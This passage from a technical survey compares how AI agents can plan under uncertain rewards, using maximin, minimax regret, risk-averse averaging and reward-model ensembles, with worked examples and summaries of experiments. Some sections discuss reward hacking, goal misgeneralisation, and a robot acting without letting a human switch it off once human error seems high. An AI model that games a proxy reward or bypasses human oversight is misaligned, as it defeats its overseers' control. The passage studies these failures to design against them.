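The master problem includes only the pairs of reward functions and rival policies found so far. A single linear program finds the policy f whose maximum regret against those pairs is smallest. That regret is a lower bound on the true minimax regret, because the adversary can choose only from those pairs.

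The subproblem keeps f fixed and searches the whole candidate set for the reward function and rival that give f its largest regret. If this regret equals the one the master problem computed for f, no omitted pair would change the answer, so the procedure stops. Otherwise, it adds the new pair to the list and solves the master problem again.

In the archive case, suppose the list starts with H1 and its best policy, C. The master problem picks C, which has a regret of 0 under H1. The subproblem finds that C falls short of A by 8 under H2, so it adds H2 and A to the list. The master problem now picks B with probability 0.8 and C with probability 0.2, for a regret of 3.2. The subproblem finds no regret above 3.2, so the procedure stops.

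The subproblem takes up nearly all the computing time. Regan and Boutilier use a yes-or-no variable for each state and action to record whether the rival takes that action in that state. These variables make the subproblem a mixed-integer program, which can take far longer to solve than a linear one. In their tests, the exact method was practical only for small problems. But the gap between the two figures shrank quickly in the early rounds, and an agent that stops early still knows the largest regret of its current policy.

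They also tested a faster approximation, the linear relaxation, which lets the yes-or-no variables take fractional values, so the subproblem becomes a linear program. The value it gives for the rival is unreliable, but the reward function it finds still belongs to the candidate set, so the agent can plan for it in the ordinary way and add the resulting pair to the list.

The relaxation can miss the most damaging reward function, so the procedure may stop too soon. In tests on random problems, the average error in minimax regret was well under 10 per cent. The relaxation also gives only a lower bound on a policy's regret, so the agent can't guarantee a maximum regret, as it could with the exact subproblem.

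### An adversary that changes its mind

Planning algorithms often work backwards one step at a time, which would be much faster than constraint generation. Maximin can use this method, but Regan and Boutilier argue that for regret it gives the adversary too much power by letting it choose new rewards at each step. Suppose the rival sorts a folder on Monday and the agent sorts the same folder on Tuesday. Ignoring the discount, the two plans earn the same reward, however much the owner values sorting it. An adversary that could change the reward overnight would make it high on Monday and low on Tuesday, and the agent would seem to have a large regret.

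This can change which policy the agent chooses. Suppose the assistant can reorganise letters today and photographs tomorrow. Under one candidate, reorganising the letters is worth 6 and the photographs −4. Under the other, reorganising the letters is worth −4 and the photographs 3. Doing nothing is worth 0.

| Plan | Value under first candidate | Value under second candidate | Largest regret, same candidate both days | Largest regret, new candidate each day |
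|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |
| Letters only | 6 | −4 | 7 | **7** |
| Photographs only | −4 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 2 | −1 | **4** | 8 |

If one candidate is right throughout, the assistant should reorganise both, since either candidate's loss on one day is partly offset by its gain on the other. If the adversary can change which candidate is right overnight, it can make both days bad, so the assistant leaves the photographs alone. When the right candidate does not in fact change, this caution raises the assistant's largest regret from 4 to 7.

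Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, propose a compromise in which the adversary may change its choice only every n steps. A larger n gives a more accurate figure but takes longer to compute. They tested this on 250 random versions of a medical problem with uncertain patient responses to treatment. They scaled each policy's largest regret so that the worst method scored 1. As n rose from 1 to 3, their method's average score fell from 0.596 to 0.497, while average computing time rose from 5 to 78 seconds.

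The original paper also claimed an exact step-by-step solution for problems where the uncertainty at each state and action is independent of the rest. In 2023, Rigter and colleagues added a corrigendum describing an error in the paper, so designers should check that claim before relying on it.

### Using regret to choose questions

Regan and Boutilier computed regret mainly to decide what to ask a user. They asked whether the reward for a particular action in a particular state was at least b, where b was the midpoint of the range of values the reward could still have, so either answer halved the range. The user could answer each question by comparing a sure outcome with a gamble.

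They compared two ways of choosing which reward to ask about. The first picked the reward with the widest range of possible values. The second, which they call the current solution strategy, multiplied the width of each reward's range by how often the agent's policy or the adversary's rival policy would collect that reward, then picked the reward with the largest result. Asking about a reward that neither policy collects can't reduce the regret between them.

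They combined each strategy with minimax regret and with maximin, which gave four procedures, and tested them on 20 random problems with 10 states and 5 actions. Each problem had 50 unknown rewards, and the computer answered every question using a hidden true reward function. After each answer, they measured the policy's worst-case value and largest regret over the remaining candidate reward functions, and its actual regret under the true one.

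Minimax regret with the current solution strategy did very well on all three measures. It brought the largest regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The policy was then provably optimal, because it was best under every reward function that remained. The policy was already close to optimal after fewer than 50 questions, but proving this took more questions. Except at the very start, minimax regret even had better worst-case values than the maximin procedures, because its questions were more informative.

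It did this without learning most of the reward function. The final ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width, compared with 15.6 per cent when minimax regret was combined with questions about the widest range. The current solution strategy used no questions on most of the rewards and up to eight on each of a few important ones, enough to narrow a range to 1/256 of its original width.

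A second test involved dividing three units of computing resources between two servers as demand changed. Each server had three demand levels, which gave 90 states and 10 actions. Answering each question took a lot of computation because a server had to run simulations to work out the value of a given amount of resources. The same procedure brought both the largest regret and the actual regret almost to zero after 200 questions. It required questions about only 12 per cent of the rewards, compared with about 68 per cent for maximin with the current solution strategy. This test used the linear relaxation, so the low figure for largest regret isn't a guarantee. The actual regret is better evidence, but the experimenters could measure it only because they had chosen the true rewards.

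These are strong results for choosing questions by regret, but the simulated users knew their exact rewards and never made a mistake. Regan and Boutilier left noisy answers to future work. The problems were also tiny compared with those a working AI system would face. The experiments didn't include an agent that used the expected value rule, so they don't show whether choosing questions by regret works better than choosing them with a good prior.

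### Faster algorithms

Later methods avoid the yes-or-no variables by first listing every policy that is best under at least one candidate reward function. The adversary's rival policy is always on this list, so the agent can take each policy on it in turn and find the most damaging reward function with an ordinary linear program.

Oh and Kim build the list by moving through the space of reward functions. In the archive case, suppose every weighted average of H1 and H2 is also a candidate. Starting from H1, the algorithm finds that C is best and calculates that it remains so until the weight on H1 falls to 0.6. Across that boundary, it finds that B is best until the weight falls to 0.25, where A overtakes it. With more unknowns, the region where a policy is best has more boundaries, and the algorithm checks which policy is best across each one.

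This method's running time grows in proportion to the number of policies on the list, which is an improvement on the earlier method. But that number can be as large as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. In the largest tests, with 64 states, 5 actions and rewards described by four numbers, the list averaged about 10,700 policies. An approximate version that listed about 840 policies came within 1 per cent of the true minimax regret in 33 seconds. The earlier method took 147 seconds to come within 10 per cent and had not come within 1 per cent when the 20-minute limit ran out.

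The full list of nondominated policies is usually too large to be much help, as Regan and Boutilier acknowledge in *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*. They therefore add and remove policies while questioning the user. Their earlier paper, *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (2010), found that a small part of the list could give very close approximations.

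### Preparing several policies

In some settings, people will learn which candidate is right shortly before the agent acts, but they can't prepare a separate policy for each one. A hospital, for example, may have to validate every treatment protocol in advance. In *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (August 2026), Lutz, Vos and colleagues study which k policies to prepare in order to minimise the largest possible remaining regret, given that the user will pick the best prepared policy once the right candidate is known. In the archive case, the best single option has a largest regret of 4, but preparing both A and C reduces it to zero.

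Lutz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even when k is 1. Their proof starts from the logic puzzle of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each variable becomes a state in which the agent chooses true or false, and each clause becomes a candidate environment in which the agent earns 1 if its choices satisfy that clause. A policy with zero regret exists only if the puzzle has a solution.

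The proof covers policies that take one fixed action in each state and environments that differ in where actions lead, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard when only the rewards differ. With a finite list of reward functions and a single randomised policy, the linear program for minimax regret still works.

The KAPS algorithm divides the candidates into k groups and searches for the best policy for each group. It doesn't need to check every division, because adding a candidate to a group can never lower the group's minimax regret. If a partly filled group already does worse than the best solution found so far, KAPS discards every division that contains it. It searches for policies in a similar way, fixing or ruling out one action at a time.

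With k set to 1 and a limit of five minutes, KAPS found the lowest regret, or tied for it, on 11 of 13 test problems, and was only 0.01 worse on the other two. It proved its answer optimal on nine problems, compared with three for an earlier exact method.

The tests most relevant to uncertain values were about maintaining a machine that wears out, because the 18 candidates differed only in the costs of repair and replacement. The expected value rule with an equal prior plans for the average of these costs. In the smallest version, this gave a largest regret of 580, while KAPS proved that the minimum was 555. In versions with 51 and 501 states, the figures were 220 against 203 and 63.3 against 59.9, so averaging was about 5% to 8% above the minimum across the three. A simple shortcut, which finds the best policy for each candidate and keeps the policy whose largest regret is lowest, matched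 KAPS on all three in about a second, though it couldn't prove that its answers were optimal.

Preparing a second policy eliminated regret in two of the six types of problem and reduced it substantially in the others. Further policies helped less. In the maintenance problem with k set to 2, KAPS proved its answers optimal within about 100 seconds on a laptop, even with about 500 states or 100 candidates. The reductions in regret depend on somebody identifying the right candidate before the agent starts. If the archive's owner still can't be reached, the assistant can't tell whether to use A or C.

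## What have experiments with average and worst-case rewards found?

Researchers have mostly tested these rules on simulated robots and language models, because they can hide the true reward from the agent and then check how well it did. The source of uncertainty varies between experiments. Some agents don't know what a person wants, which is the archive assistant's problem. Others have a learned score that contains errors, and still others know the goal but meet unfamiliar surroundings. A rule that works well in one situation may not work well in another.

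### Lavaland

In 2017, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their idea in Lavaland, a grid that a robot crosses to reach a target. Alice, an engineer, writes the robot's reward for maps that are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass. She forgets to mention lava, which covers 5 per cent of the test maps. The robot samples reward functions that fit her written one and takes the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. The researchers measured how often it touched lava.

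In one version, the robot could recognise lava, but nothing in training showed what lava was worth. In another, it had two sensors that agreed on every training map, but one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A hard version gave the robot 50 raw measurements of each cell and no lava detector. The maximin robot did substantially better than a robot that took Alice's reward literally. Both did worse when Alice wrote her reward in terms of a classifier's labels, because the classifier could label a lava cell as the target before the robot evaluated it.

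The way the robot took the minimum made the biggest difference. It could use the single sampled reward function that was worst for a whole path, or the worst one for each step separately. Suppose one sampled function values lava at −5 and mud at 5, and another values lava at 5 and mud at −5. A path that crosses one cell of each is worth 0 under both functions, so it looks harmless when the minimum is taken over the whole path, but taking the minimum at each step gives −10.

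Taking the minimum at each step was much more reliable than taking it over the whole path. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suspect that this is because their samples were limited, since a whole-path minimum works only if a single sampled reward function penalises every dangerous terrain. Regan and Boutilier criticised adversaries that can switch reward functions between steps for exaggerating regret, but here the switching made up for gaps in the set of candidate functions.

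The researchers think that average training behaviour was the best reference point because the maps were similar, so the robot could usually find a path much like those it had taken before.

Lavaland tests uncertainty about values, but it doesn't compare maximin with the expected value rule. The comparison robot had no uncertainty about values, so the results don't separate the benefit of considering several reward functions from the benefit of planning for the worst one. The researchers also acknowledge that their robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, so it would steer around a pot of gold as carefully as around lava.

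### Learning from an expert's choices

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, gave the agent demonstrations instead of a written reward. In their example, there are two routes and two candidate reward functions. An expert takes the top route, worth 100 under one candidate and 70 under the other. The bottom route is worth 90 under both. An agent trained by apprenticeship learning, a standard form of imitation, has to do at least as well as the expert under every candidate, so it takes the top route and might get only 70. A maximin agent takes the bottom route and is sure of getting 90.

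Huang and colleagues allow the expert to fall short of the best by up to 25, so the expert's choice doesn't rule out the candidate under which the bottom route is better. Minimax regret also picks the bottom route, because it can fall short by at most 10, while the top route can fall short by 20. The expected value rule picks the bottom route unless the candidate that favours the top route has a probability above two thirds.

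A small change would make the two worst-case rules lead to different choices. If the bottom route were worth 75 under both candidates, maximin would still pick it, because the top route could be worth as little as 70. Minimax regret would follow the expert and pick the top route, because it could fall short of the better route by at most 5, compared with 25 for the bottom route.

Huang and colleagues then ran a test much like Lavaland. An expert showed how to cross a 10-by-10 grid with four types of terrain, and the agent had to cross a 50-by-50 grid that added a fifth type. The maximin agent avoided the new terrain and used the others in proportions close to the expert's. The comparison agent, which had a randomly chosen value for the new terrain, crossed it. Again, they didn't test an agent that planned for the average reward.

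Their other experiment shows how maximin's caution can shrink as evidence comes in. An agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart, with a blue block to the left of the centre and a yellow block to the right. It didn't know what would happen if it passed either block. One expert had worked with only the blue block present and kept to the right. After learning from this expert alone, the agent stayed near the centre and avoided both blocks. A second expert had worked with only the yellow block present and passed it freely. After learning from both experts, the agent ranged further to the right.

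The outcome here depended mostly on the set of candidate reward functions. The decision rule stayed the same throughout, but the second expert's behaviour removed the candidates that made the yellow block dangerous.

### Averaging over the worst few per cent

Conditional value at risk is a compromise between maximin and the expected value rule. It averages over a chosen share of the worst cases, such as the worst few per cent, weighted by their probabilities. If the share is 100 per cent, the result is the expected value, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the worst case.

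In the archive case, the worst cases for B and C come from H2, which has a probability of 0.2. If the assistant averages over the worst 20 per cent of cases or less, only H2 counts, and it leaves the archive alone (A), as it would under maximin. If it averages over the worst 40 per cent, H2 and H1 each make up half of that share. B then scores (−2 + 6)/2 = 2 and C scores (−8 + 10)/2 = 1, so the assistant picks B. It picks A when the share is below about 27 per cent, B between 27 and 50 per cent, and C above 50 per cent.

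This rule is less sensitive to far-fetched candidates than maximin is. Adding H4, which has a probability of 0.001 and values A at −50, made maximin switch from A to B. An agent that averages over the worst 5 per cent gives A a score of −50 × 0.001/0.05 = −1 and B a score of −2, so it still picks A. It would switch to B only if H4 valued A below −100. Unlike maximin, however, this rule requires a prior.

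Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, blend this measure with the ordinary average. Their agent maximises

λ × (average value) + (1 − λ) × (conditional value at risk),

where λ runs from 0 to 1. If the archive assistant averages over the worst 20 per cent, it picks A when λ is below 0.31, B when λ is between 0.31 and 0.75, and C when λ is higher. Their reason for leaving the choice to the designer is that tasks differ. A car that sees an unknown object in the road should assume it is a hazard, while a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern has much less to lose.

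The method has two versions. One uses a policy's value directly, and the other subtracts the value of a demonstrator's behaviour. Brown and colleagues call the difference "baseline regret", although ordinary regret compares a policy with the best one available. Suppose the archive's owner had once carried out a partial reorganisation. B would then score zero under both candidates, and if the assistant looked at only the worst few per cent, with λ at 0, it would pick B instead of A.

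They tested the version without a demonstrator on a factory machine that wears out. In each of four stages of wear, the agent could replace parts or do nothing. Doing nothing was cheaper on average but had a small chance of being very expensive. The agent planned with 2,000 sampled reward functions and measured risk over the worst 1 per cent. With λ at 1, it never replaced anything. With λ at 0, it always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two before it. Intermediate settings gave up a little average value for a large improvement in the worst cases.

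The next experiment compared the two versions. A demonstrator crossed a grid using only white cells, which suggested that red cells were worse but not by how much. With λ at 0, the agent whose value was measured relative to the demonstrator's never entered a red cell, while the agent that used values directly took a short cut through one. Some of the sampled reward functions also penalized white cells, so the longer route scored badly under them. Subtracting the demonstrator's value made red cells look like the main danger, because the demonstrator had also incurred the penalties for white cells.

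Brown and colleagues also compared their blended rule with an older maximin method that penalises the largest departure from the demonstration. The agent using the older method avoided red cells, but in trying to match how often the demonstrator had visited each type of cell, it wandered and was slow to finish. The blended rule did better both on average and in the worst cases. However, the researchers calculated these results over the agent's own sample of reward functions, so they would not have noticed if the sample had missed the true one.

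### A direct comparison with the average

*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to robots with continuous movement and scored them on the true task. Its experiments also include an agent that plans for the average of the same sampled reward functions, a comparison the Lavaland experiments lacked.

In one task, a robot had to pick up rubbish in a white area and stay out of the surrounding grey area. It learned from three comparisons between pairs of human demonstrations. The comparisons left open whether people liked the rubbish collection or just liked the robot being on white ground. The results are averages over ten training runs.

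| Method | What the robot plans for | Pieces collected | Steps in grey area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended rule, λ = 0.8 | Average and worst 5% of sampled rewards | 8.4 | 0.1 |
| Bayesian REX | Average of the same sampled rewards | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Preference-based learning | One best-fitting reward | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Behavioural cloning | None; it copies the preferred demonstrations | 3.4 | 2.7 |

The average reward function gave about as much credit for being on white ground as for picking up rubbish, so the robot had little reason to collect anything. Nearly all of the sampled functions rewarded collecting rubbish, however, and some penalised white ground. Caution about the reward therefore made the robot more active, because it also had to do tolerably well under the functions that penalised staying on white ground.

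The blended rule also did well at the Atari game Boxing, where the agent landed about 24 more punches than it received. None of the five other methods had a margin above about 2. The average reward function rewarded hitting the opponent but did not account for the risk of being hit.

In a test with a robot arm, the blended rule mostly kept the arm out of a region whose value the demonstrations had not revealed. The arm spent an average of 1.7 steps there, compared with 13.5 when it planned for the average reward. It spent about as long at its target under both rules, 102 steps with the blended rule and 94.5 with the average reward. Results varied so much between episodes that this difference is weak evidence that either rule does better at reaching the target.

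These are the clearest results in favour of protecting against bad cases when values are uncertain, but for the rubbish and boxing tasks, Javed and colleagues reported the value of λ that had worked best. A designer who didn't know the true reward couldn't choose λ that way.

More caution didn't always improve results, even in the worst cases. In a navigation task, crossing grey ground had an average reward of 5 but a 5 per cent chance of a loss of 500. As λ fell, the robot went further out of its way to avoid the grey ground. But the robot trained with λ at 0 had a worse average and worse bad cases than the one trained at 0.2. In theory, its bad cases can't be worse, since training with λ at 0 optimises only for them. The likely cause is that training became unstable when it depended on so few of the sampled reward functions.

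### Several reward models for one language model

A language model trained on a reward model's scores may learn to produce responses that score well only because of the reward model's mistakes, which is one form of reward hacking. A common defence is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. Developers can use the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a penalty for the variance between models.

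*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (August 2026) argues that none of these is uniquely correct, since each responds to different errors in the models. It cites Coste and colleagues, who found in a 2024 comparison that cautious ways of combining scores substantially reduced reward hacking, particularly when some of the human labels were wrong. It also cites Gleave and Irving, who found in 2022 that disagreement within an ensemble was only weakly related to how wrong the models were. Using that disagreement to choose which comparisons to collect worked no better than choosing them at random. They suggested this was partly because all the reward models came from the same underlying language model and so resembled one another.

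In June, Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that the three methods are special cases of one formula. If a response has an uncertain reward r, a pessimistic agent should treat it as worth

−β log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the average over the possible rewards and β is a positive number. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to zero gives the minimum. Keeping only the first two terms of an approximation for large β gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

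In the archive case, the assistant's choice changes with β. With β at 100, B scores 4.3 and C scores 6.1, so the assistant picks C. With β at 10, B scores 3.8 and C scores 3.0, so it picks B. With β at 1, B scores −0.4 and C scores −6.4, and it leaves the archive alone.

The variance penalty can make the assistant reject a better option, because it counts an unexpectedly good result as a risk. Suppose a new option is worth 20 under H1 and 1 under H2, so it dominates leaving the archive alone. Its mean is 16.2 and its variance is 57.8. With β at 1, its penalised score is 16.2 − 28.9 = −12.7, so the assistant does nothing. The full formula avoids this fault and gives the option a score of about 2.6.

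*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (May 2026) explains why even a plain average of reward models helps. If a reward model's scores are close to the true ones on the responses that the language model would give before being trained on those scores, then higher scores from the reward model carry over to the true reward. Averaging reward models from different training runs removes mistakes that vary from run to run, because it brings the combined score closer to what such runs produce on average. It can't remove a mistake that every run makes, such as a preference for long answers that was already in the human data.

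Most ensembles vary only in ways that expose the first kind of mistake. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), developers usually train the same kind of model with different random seeds, and sometimes with resampled data. Each model is another attempt to learn the same score, so these results mainly concern errors in learning. Three reward models may give a response similar scores because they all reflect the majority's taste, even if a minority of users would hate the response. Ensembles also take more compute to train and run than a single model. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists designs that need less, including one in which the models share most of their network and differ only in the final layer.

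Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, study a problem closer to uncertainty about values, in which the people who use a language model may want different things from the people who supplied its training data. Their method trains for the worst distribution of data within a fixed distance of the original. It did better than ordinary training and earlier robust methods on mixtures of preferences absent from training. The worst case here is a population with a somewhat different mix of preferences. If the fixed distance is small, the distributions within it won't include a population made up entirely of people like the user in H2.

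### When the written reward is only a rough guide

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, April 2026) is the most detailed recent test of maximin. The agent has a written reward, called the proxy, and a reference policy, such as the way people already do the task. It assumes that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that the reference policy visits. It treats every reward function with that correlation as a candidate and plans for the worst one.

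Liu and colleagues give each candidate the same average and the same spread under the reference policy. This settles both the zero and the unit, and it makes the reference policy worth zero under every candidate. The worst case for any other policy is then

r P − √(1 − r²) × √(D − P²),

where P is the policy's average proxy reward and D measures how far its behaviour departs from the reference policy. Suppose P is 1 and D is 2. If r is 0.8, the worst case is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, and the agent prefers this policy to the reference policy. If r is 0.6, the worst case is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, and it doesn't.

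The experiments tested the method on five tasks. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded speed, while the true reward depended on commuting time. In the pandemic task, the proxy left out the political cost of restrictions. Both flaws resemble Alice's mistake, so they concern what people value. In the language model task, a small reward model stood in for a much larger one, so this task tested errors in a learned score. The main comparison was with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy minus a penalty for departing from the reference policy. All scores in the table are relative to the reference policy, which scores zero.

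| Task | True reward, ORPO | True reward, maximin | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 16.9 | 12.7 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | −1.0 | 1.3 | −5.3 million | −63 |
| Blood glucose | 6,000 | 6,300 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Watering tomatoes | 6.3 | 4.6 | −1.5 | −1.4 |
| Language model | 8.3 | 5.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |

Maximin had a better worst case than ORPO in every task. On the true reward, it did better in two tasks and worse in three. This second comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because its designers choose its settings using the true reward, which nobody could do in practice. Liu and colleagues chose r using worst cases.

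The five trained maximin policies were far safer than ORPO's but still riskier, by the agent's own measure, than the reference policy. Following the reference policy has a worst case of zero, so an agent that applied maximin perfectly would never choose a policy with a lower one, yet all five trained policies had worst cases below zero. The worst-case figures also leave out situations that the reference policy never visits, where the correlation places no limit on how bad the true reward could be.

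A second version of the agent did better by limiting the candidate rewards to weighted sums of known features, such as speed and the distance between cars. When the researchers computed the worst case using only the features in the proxy, this agent scored 0.20 on traffic and 0.65 on the pandemic, both above the reference policy. When they used the features of the true reward instead, the scores fell to −0.12 and −0.17, so the protection depended on the designers having thought of the right features.

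The results also depend heavily on r, which a designer would usually have to guess. In the traffic task, Liu and colleagues tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9. The maximin agent beat the reference policy on the true reward when r was 0.3 or 0.4, and did worse at the other seven values. With a low r, the agent prepares for implausible rewards, while a high r makes it rely too much on the proxy. In the glucose task, only values of 0.7 and above worked. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with a moderate value, or estimating r from a sample of cases where people can supply the true reward.

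They also propose using minimax regret to deal with the guess. For each value of r, the agent would calculate how far a policy's worst case falls short of the best achievable worst case. It would then choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. This should reduce the excess caution, because an agent that prepared for a very low r would lose a lot if r turned out to be high. Nobody has tested the proposal yet. The agent would apply regret only to the choice of r and would still use maximin for the reward functions themselves.

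The language model task included an ensemble of the kind Eisenstein and colleagues studied. On the original scale, the true reward was 15.97 for the reference policy, 16.12 for the ensemble, 16.32 for maximin and 16.51 for ORPO. The ensemble had the highest proxy score of the four but the smallest true improvement among the trained models, as one would expect from reward hacking. However, the differences are modest and come from a single task. Liu and colleagues point out that developers could combine the approaches by using an ensemble as the proxy.

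### Minimax regret and unfamiliar surroundings

Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that is trained to find cheese in mazes. The cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner and ignore the cheese.

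Suppose the cheese is outside the corner in 1 per cent of the training mazes, and the mouse scores 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. If training stops once the average is within 0.01 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. But the mouse's largest regret is 1, because it scores 0 in some mazes where it could have scored 1.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that training can approximately maximise expected value and still produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal, if the situations that distinguish the goals are rare enough. They also prove that an agent whose largest regret is within a small margin of the minimum must come within that margin of the best possible value on the true goal, whatever mix of the available situations it later meets.

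Maximin doesn't offer the same protection. If one maze has its cheese walled off, every mouse scores 0 there. Every mouse's worst case is then 0, so maximin rates a mouse that seeks cheese the same as one that seeks corners. Regret in that maze is also 0 for every mouse, so the maze doesn't affect minimax regret, which depends on the mazes where behaviour changes the score.

The researchers also trained agents in small grid worlds. The standard method drew mazes at random from a fixed distribution, while the regret-based methods used an adversary that kept looking for mazes in which the agent fell furthest short of the best possible reward. Agents trained with the standard method pursued the wrong goal. This happened less often with the regret-based methods, and least often with the more advanced ones. The regret-based methods did not always reach the minimum regret, so the mathematical guarantee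 didn't always apply.

This is good evidence for minimax regret as a training method, but it concerns a change of environment. Every maze has the same true goal, and the mouse can see which maze it is in, so a single policy can have no regret in any of them. The archive assistant can't see whether H1 or H2 is right, so even its best randomised policy has a maximum regret of 3.2. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to agents that can't observe everything, but it weakens by the amount of regret that no policy could avoid.

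They also assume that the training reward is reliable in the rare mazes that separate the two goals, though they acknowledge that a designer's written reward may well be wrong in such unusual cases. If Alice had trained her robot this way, the adversary could have searched for maps with lava, but her reward would have given the robot no reason to avoid it.

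## When does each rule lead an agent to ask or defer?

Suppose the archive assistant can now ask someone who knows whether H1 or H2 is right. Asking reduces the value of the outcome by c, perhaps because it causes a delay or interrupts the person's day.

### The price of an answer

If the answer is H1, the assistant reorganises everything (C) and gets 10 − c. If the answer is H2, it leaves the archive alone (A) and gets −c. With a prior of 0.8 on H1, asking has an expected value of 8 − c, compared with 6.4 for choosing C without asking. Under the expected value rule, the assistant therefore asks if c is less than 1.6.

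Under minimax regret, asking falls short of the best result by exactly c, whichever candidate is right. A partial reorganisation (B) can fall short by up to 4, so the assistant asks if c is at most 4, or at most 3.2 if it may randomise between B and C. Under maximin, asking has a worst case of −c and A has a worst case of 0, so the assistant does not ask if c is above 0. If c is 0, it asks only if it uses dominance to break the tie.

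Under expected value, the largest loss the assistant would accept in order to ask depends on how unsure it is. This limit peaks at 3.2 when the prior is 0.6 and falls to 0.08 when the prior is 0.99. Under minimax regret the limit is 4 at any prior, so the assistant would interrupt a busy person because of a candidate even if it thought the odds against that candidate were a thousand to one.

Now suppose the person gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. Under the expected value rule, the assistant still picks C if the answer is H1. If the answer is H2, the probability of H1 only falls to about 0.31, so it picks B. This plan averages 7.16, so asking is worth up to 0.76. Under minimax regret, the best plan is to follow the answer. Before anything is deducted for asking, that plan falls short by an average of 1 if H1 is right and 0.8 if H2 is right, so asking is worth up to 3, provided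 the assistant sticks to the plan after hearing the answer. Under maximin, it ignores the answer even if nothing is deducted for asking, because any plan that might reorganise the archive when H2 is right has a worst case below zero.

| Most the assistant would pay | Expected value | Maximin | Minimax regret | Minimax regret, randomising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer always right | 1.6 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 |
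| Answer wrong 10% of the time | 0.76 | 0 | 3 | about 2.3 |

The maximin column depends on setting the status quo to zero under both candidates. An answer can't raise the worst case above the lower of the two best achievable values, which are 10 and 0. A already guarantees 0, so under maximin the assistant would accept no loss to get an answer. If we add 9 to every H2 value, it would accept a loss of up to 3 for a reliable answer. If we add between 10 and 14, it would accept up to 4, and if we add 18 or more, it would accept none, because C guarantees 10 without an answer. These additions don't change the largest loss it would accept under the other two rules.

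Even when the status quo is worth 0 under every candidate, a maximin agent will give up some value to get advice if the status quo is not the best option under any of them. Suppose filing by date is worth 5 under one candidate and −5 under another, and filing by subject is worth the reverse. Doing nothing guarantees 0. Asking which candidate is right guarantees 5 − c, where c is the value lost by asking, so the assistant asks if c is less than 5.

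Minimax regret can also lead an agent to turn down useful information. Sadler (2015) discusses a 1992 argument by Parmigiani that such an agent would never pay anything for certain relevant experiments. For example, there could be a third candidate under which A, B and C are worth 3, 0 and 0. A colleague can say whether this candidate is right but can't tell H1 from H2. The assistant's largest regret is 4, from choosing B when H1 is right, and the colleague's answer can't reduce it. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 on the three candidates, an assistant using the expected value rule would pay up to 1.5 for the same answer. Sadler nevertheless finds minimax regret more resilient to this objection than Parmigiani suggested.

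Grünwald and Halpern argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that an agent with a set of probability distributions instead of a single one is sometimes better off ignoring relevant information. One reason is dilation, in which new information widens the agent's range of probabilities. Suppose the assistant accepts its prior of 0.8 and then asks a colleague who might be always right, always wrong or anything in between. After either answer, the probability of H1 could be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the assistant then plans for the lowest average in that range, it leaves the archive alone and gives up the 6.4 it expected from C.

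### The off-switch game

An agent that lets a person stop it is accepting a kind of advice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues devised a game in which a robot considering an action can take it without giving the human a chance to intervene, propose it and wait, or switch itself off. If the robot waits, the human either allows the action or presses the off switch. Switching off is worth 0, and the robot doesn't know what the action is worth to the human.

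A perfectly rational human presses the switch exactly when the action is worth less than 0. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse on average than the other two choices, and that it's strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. If the action is C, acting averages 6.4 and waiting averages 8, because the human prevents the loss under H2. The gain of 1.6 equals the value of a reliable answer.

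Human error reduces this gain. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, waiting has an expected value of 8 − 9.6e, so a robot using the expected value rule acts without permission once e is above one in six. With a prior of 0.99 on H1, the threshold falls to about 0.8 per cent.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more forgiving model of error, in which the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's beliefs about the action's value follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

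σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(override).

Here π′ is how quickly the human's probability of allowing the action rises with the action's value, and Pr(override) is the probability that she goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of her decisions depending on the action's true value, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss we would expect from overrides if they were unrelated to that value.

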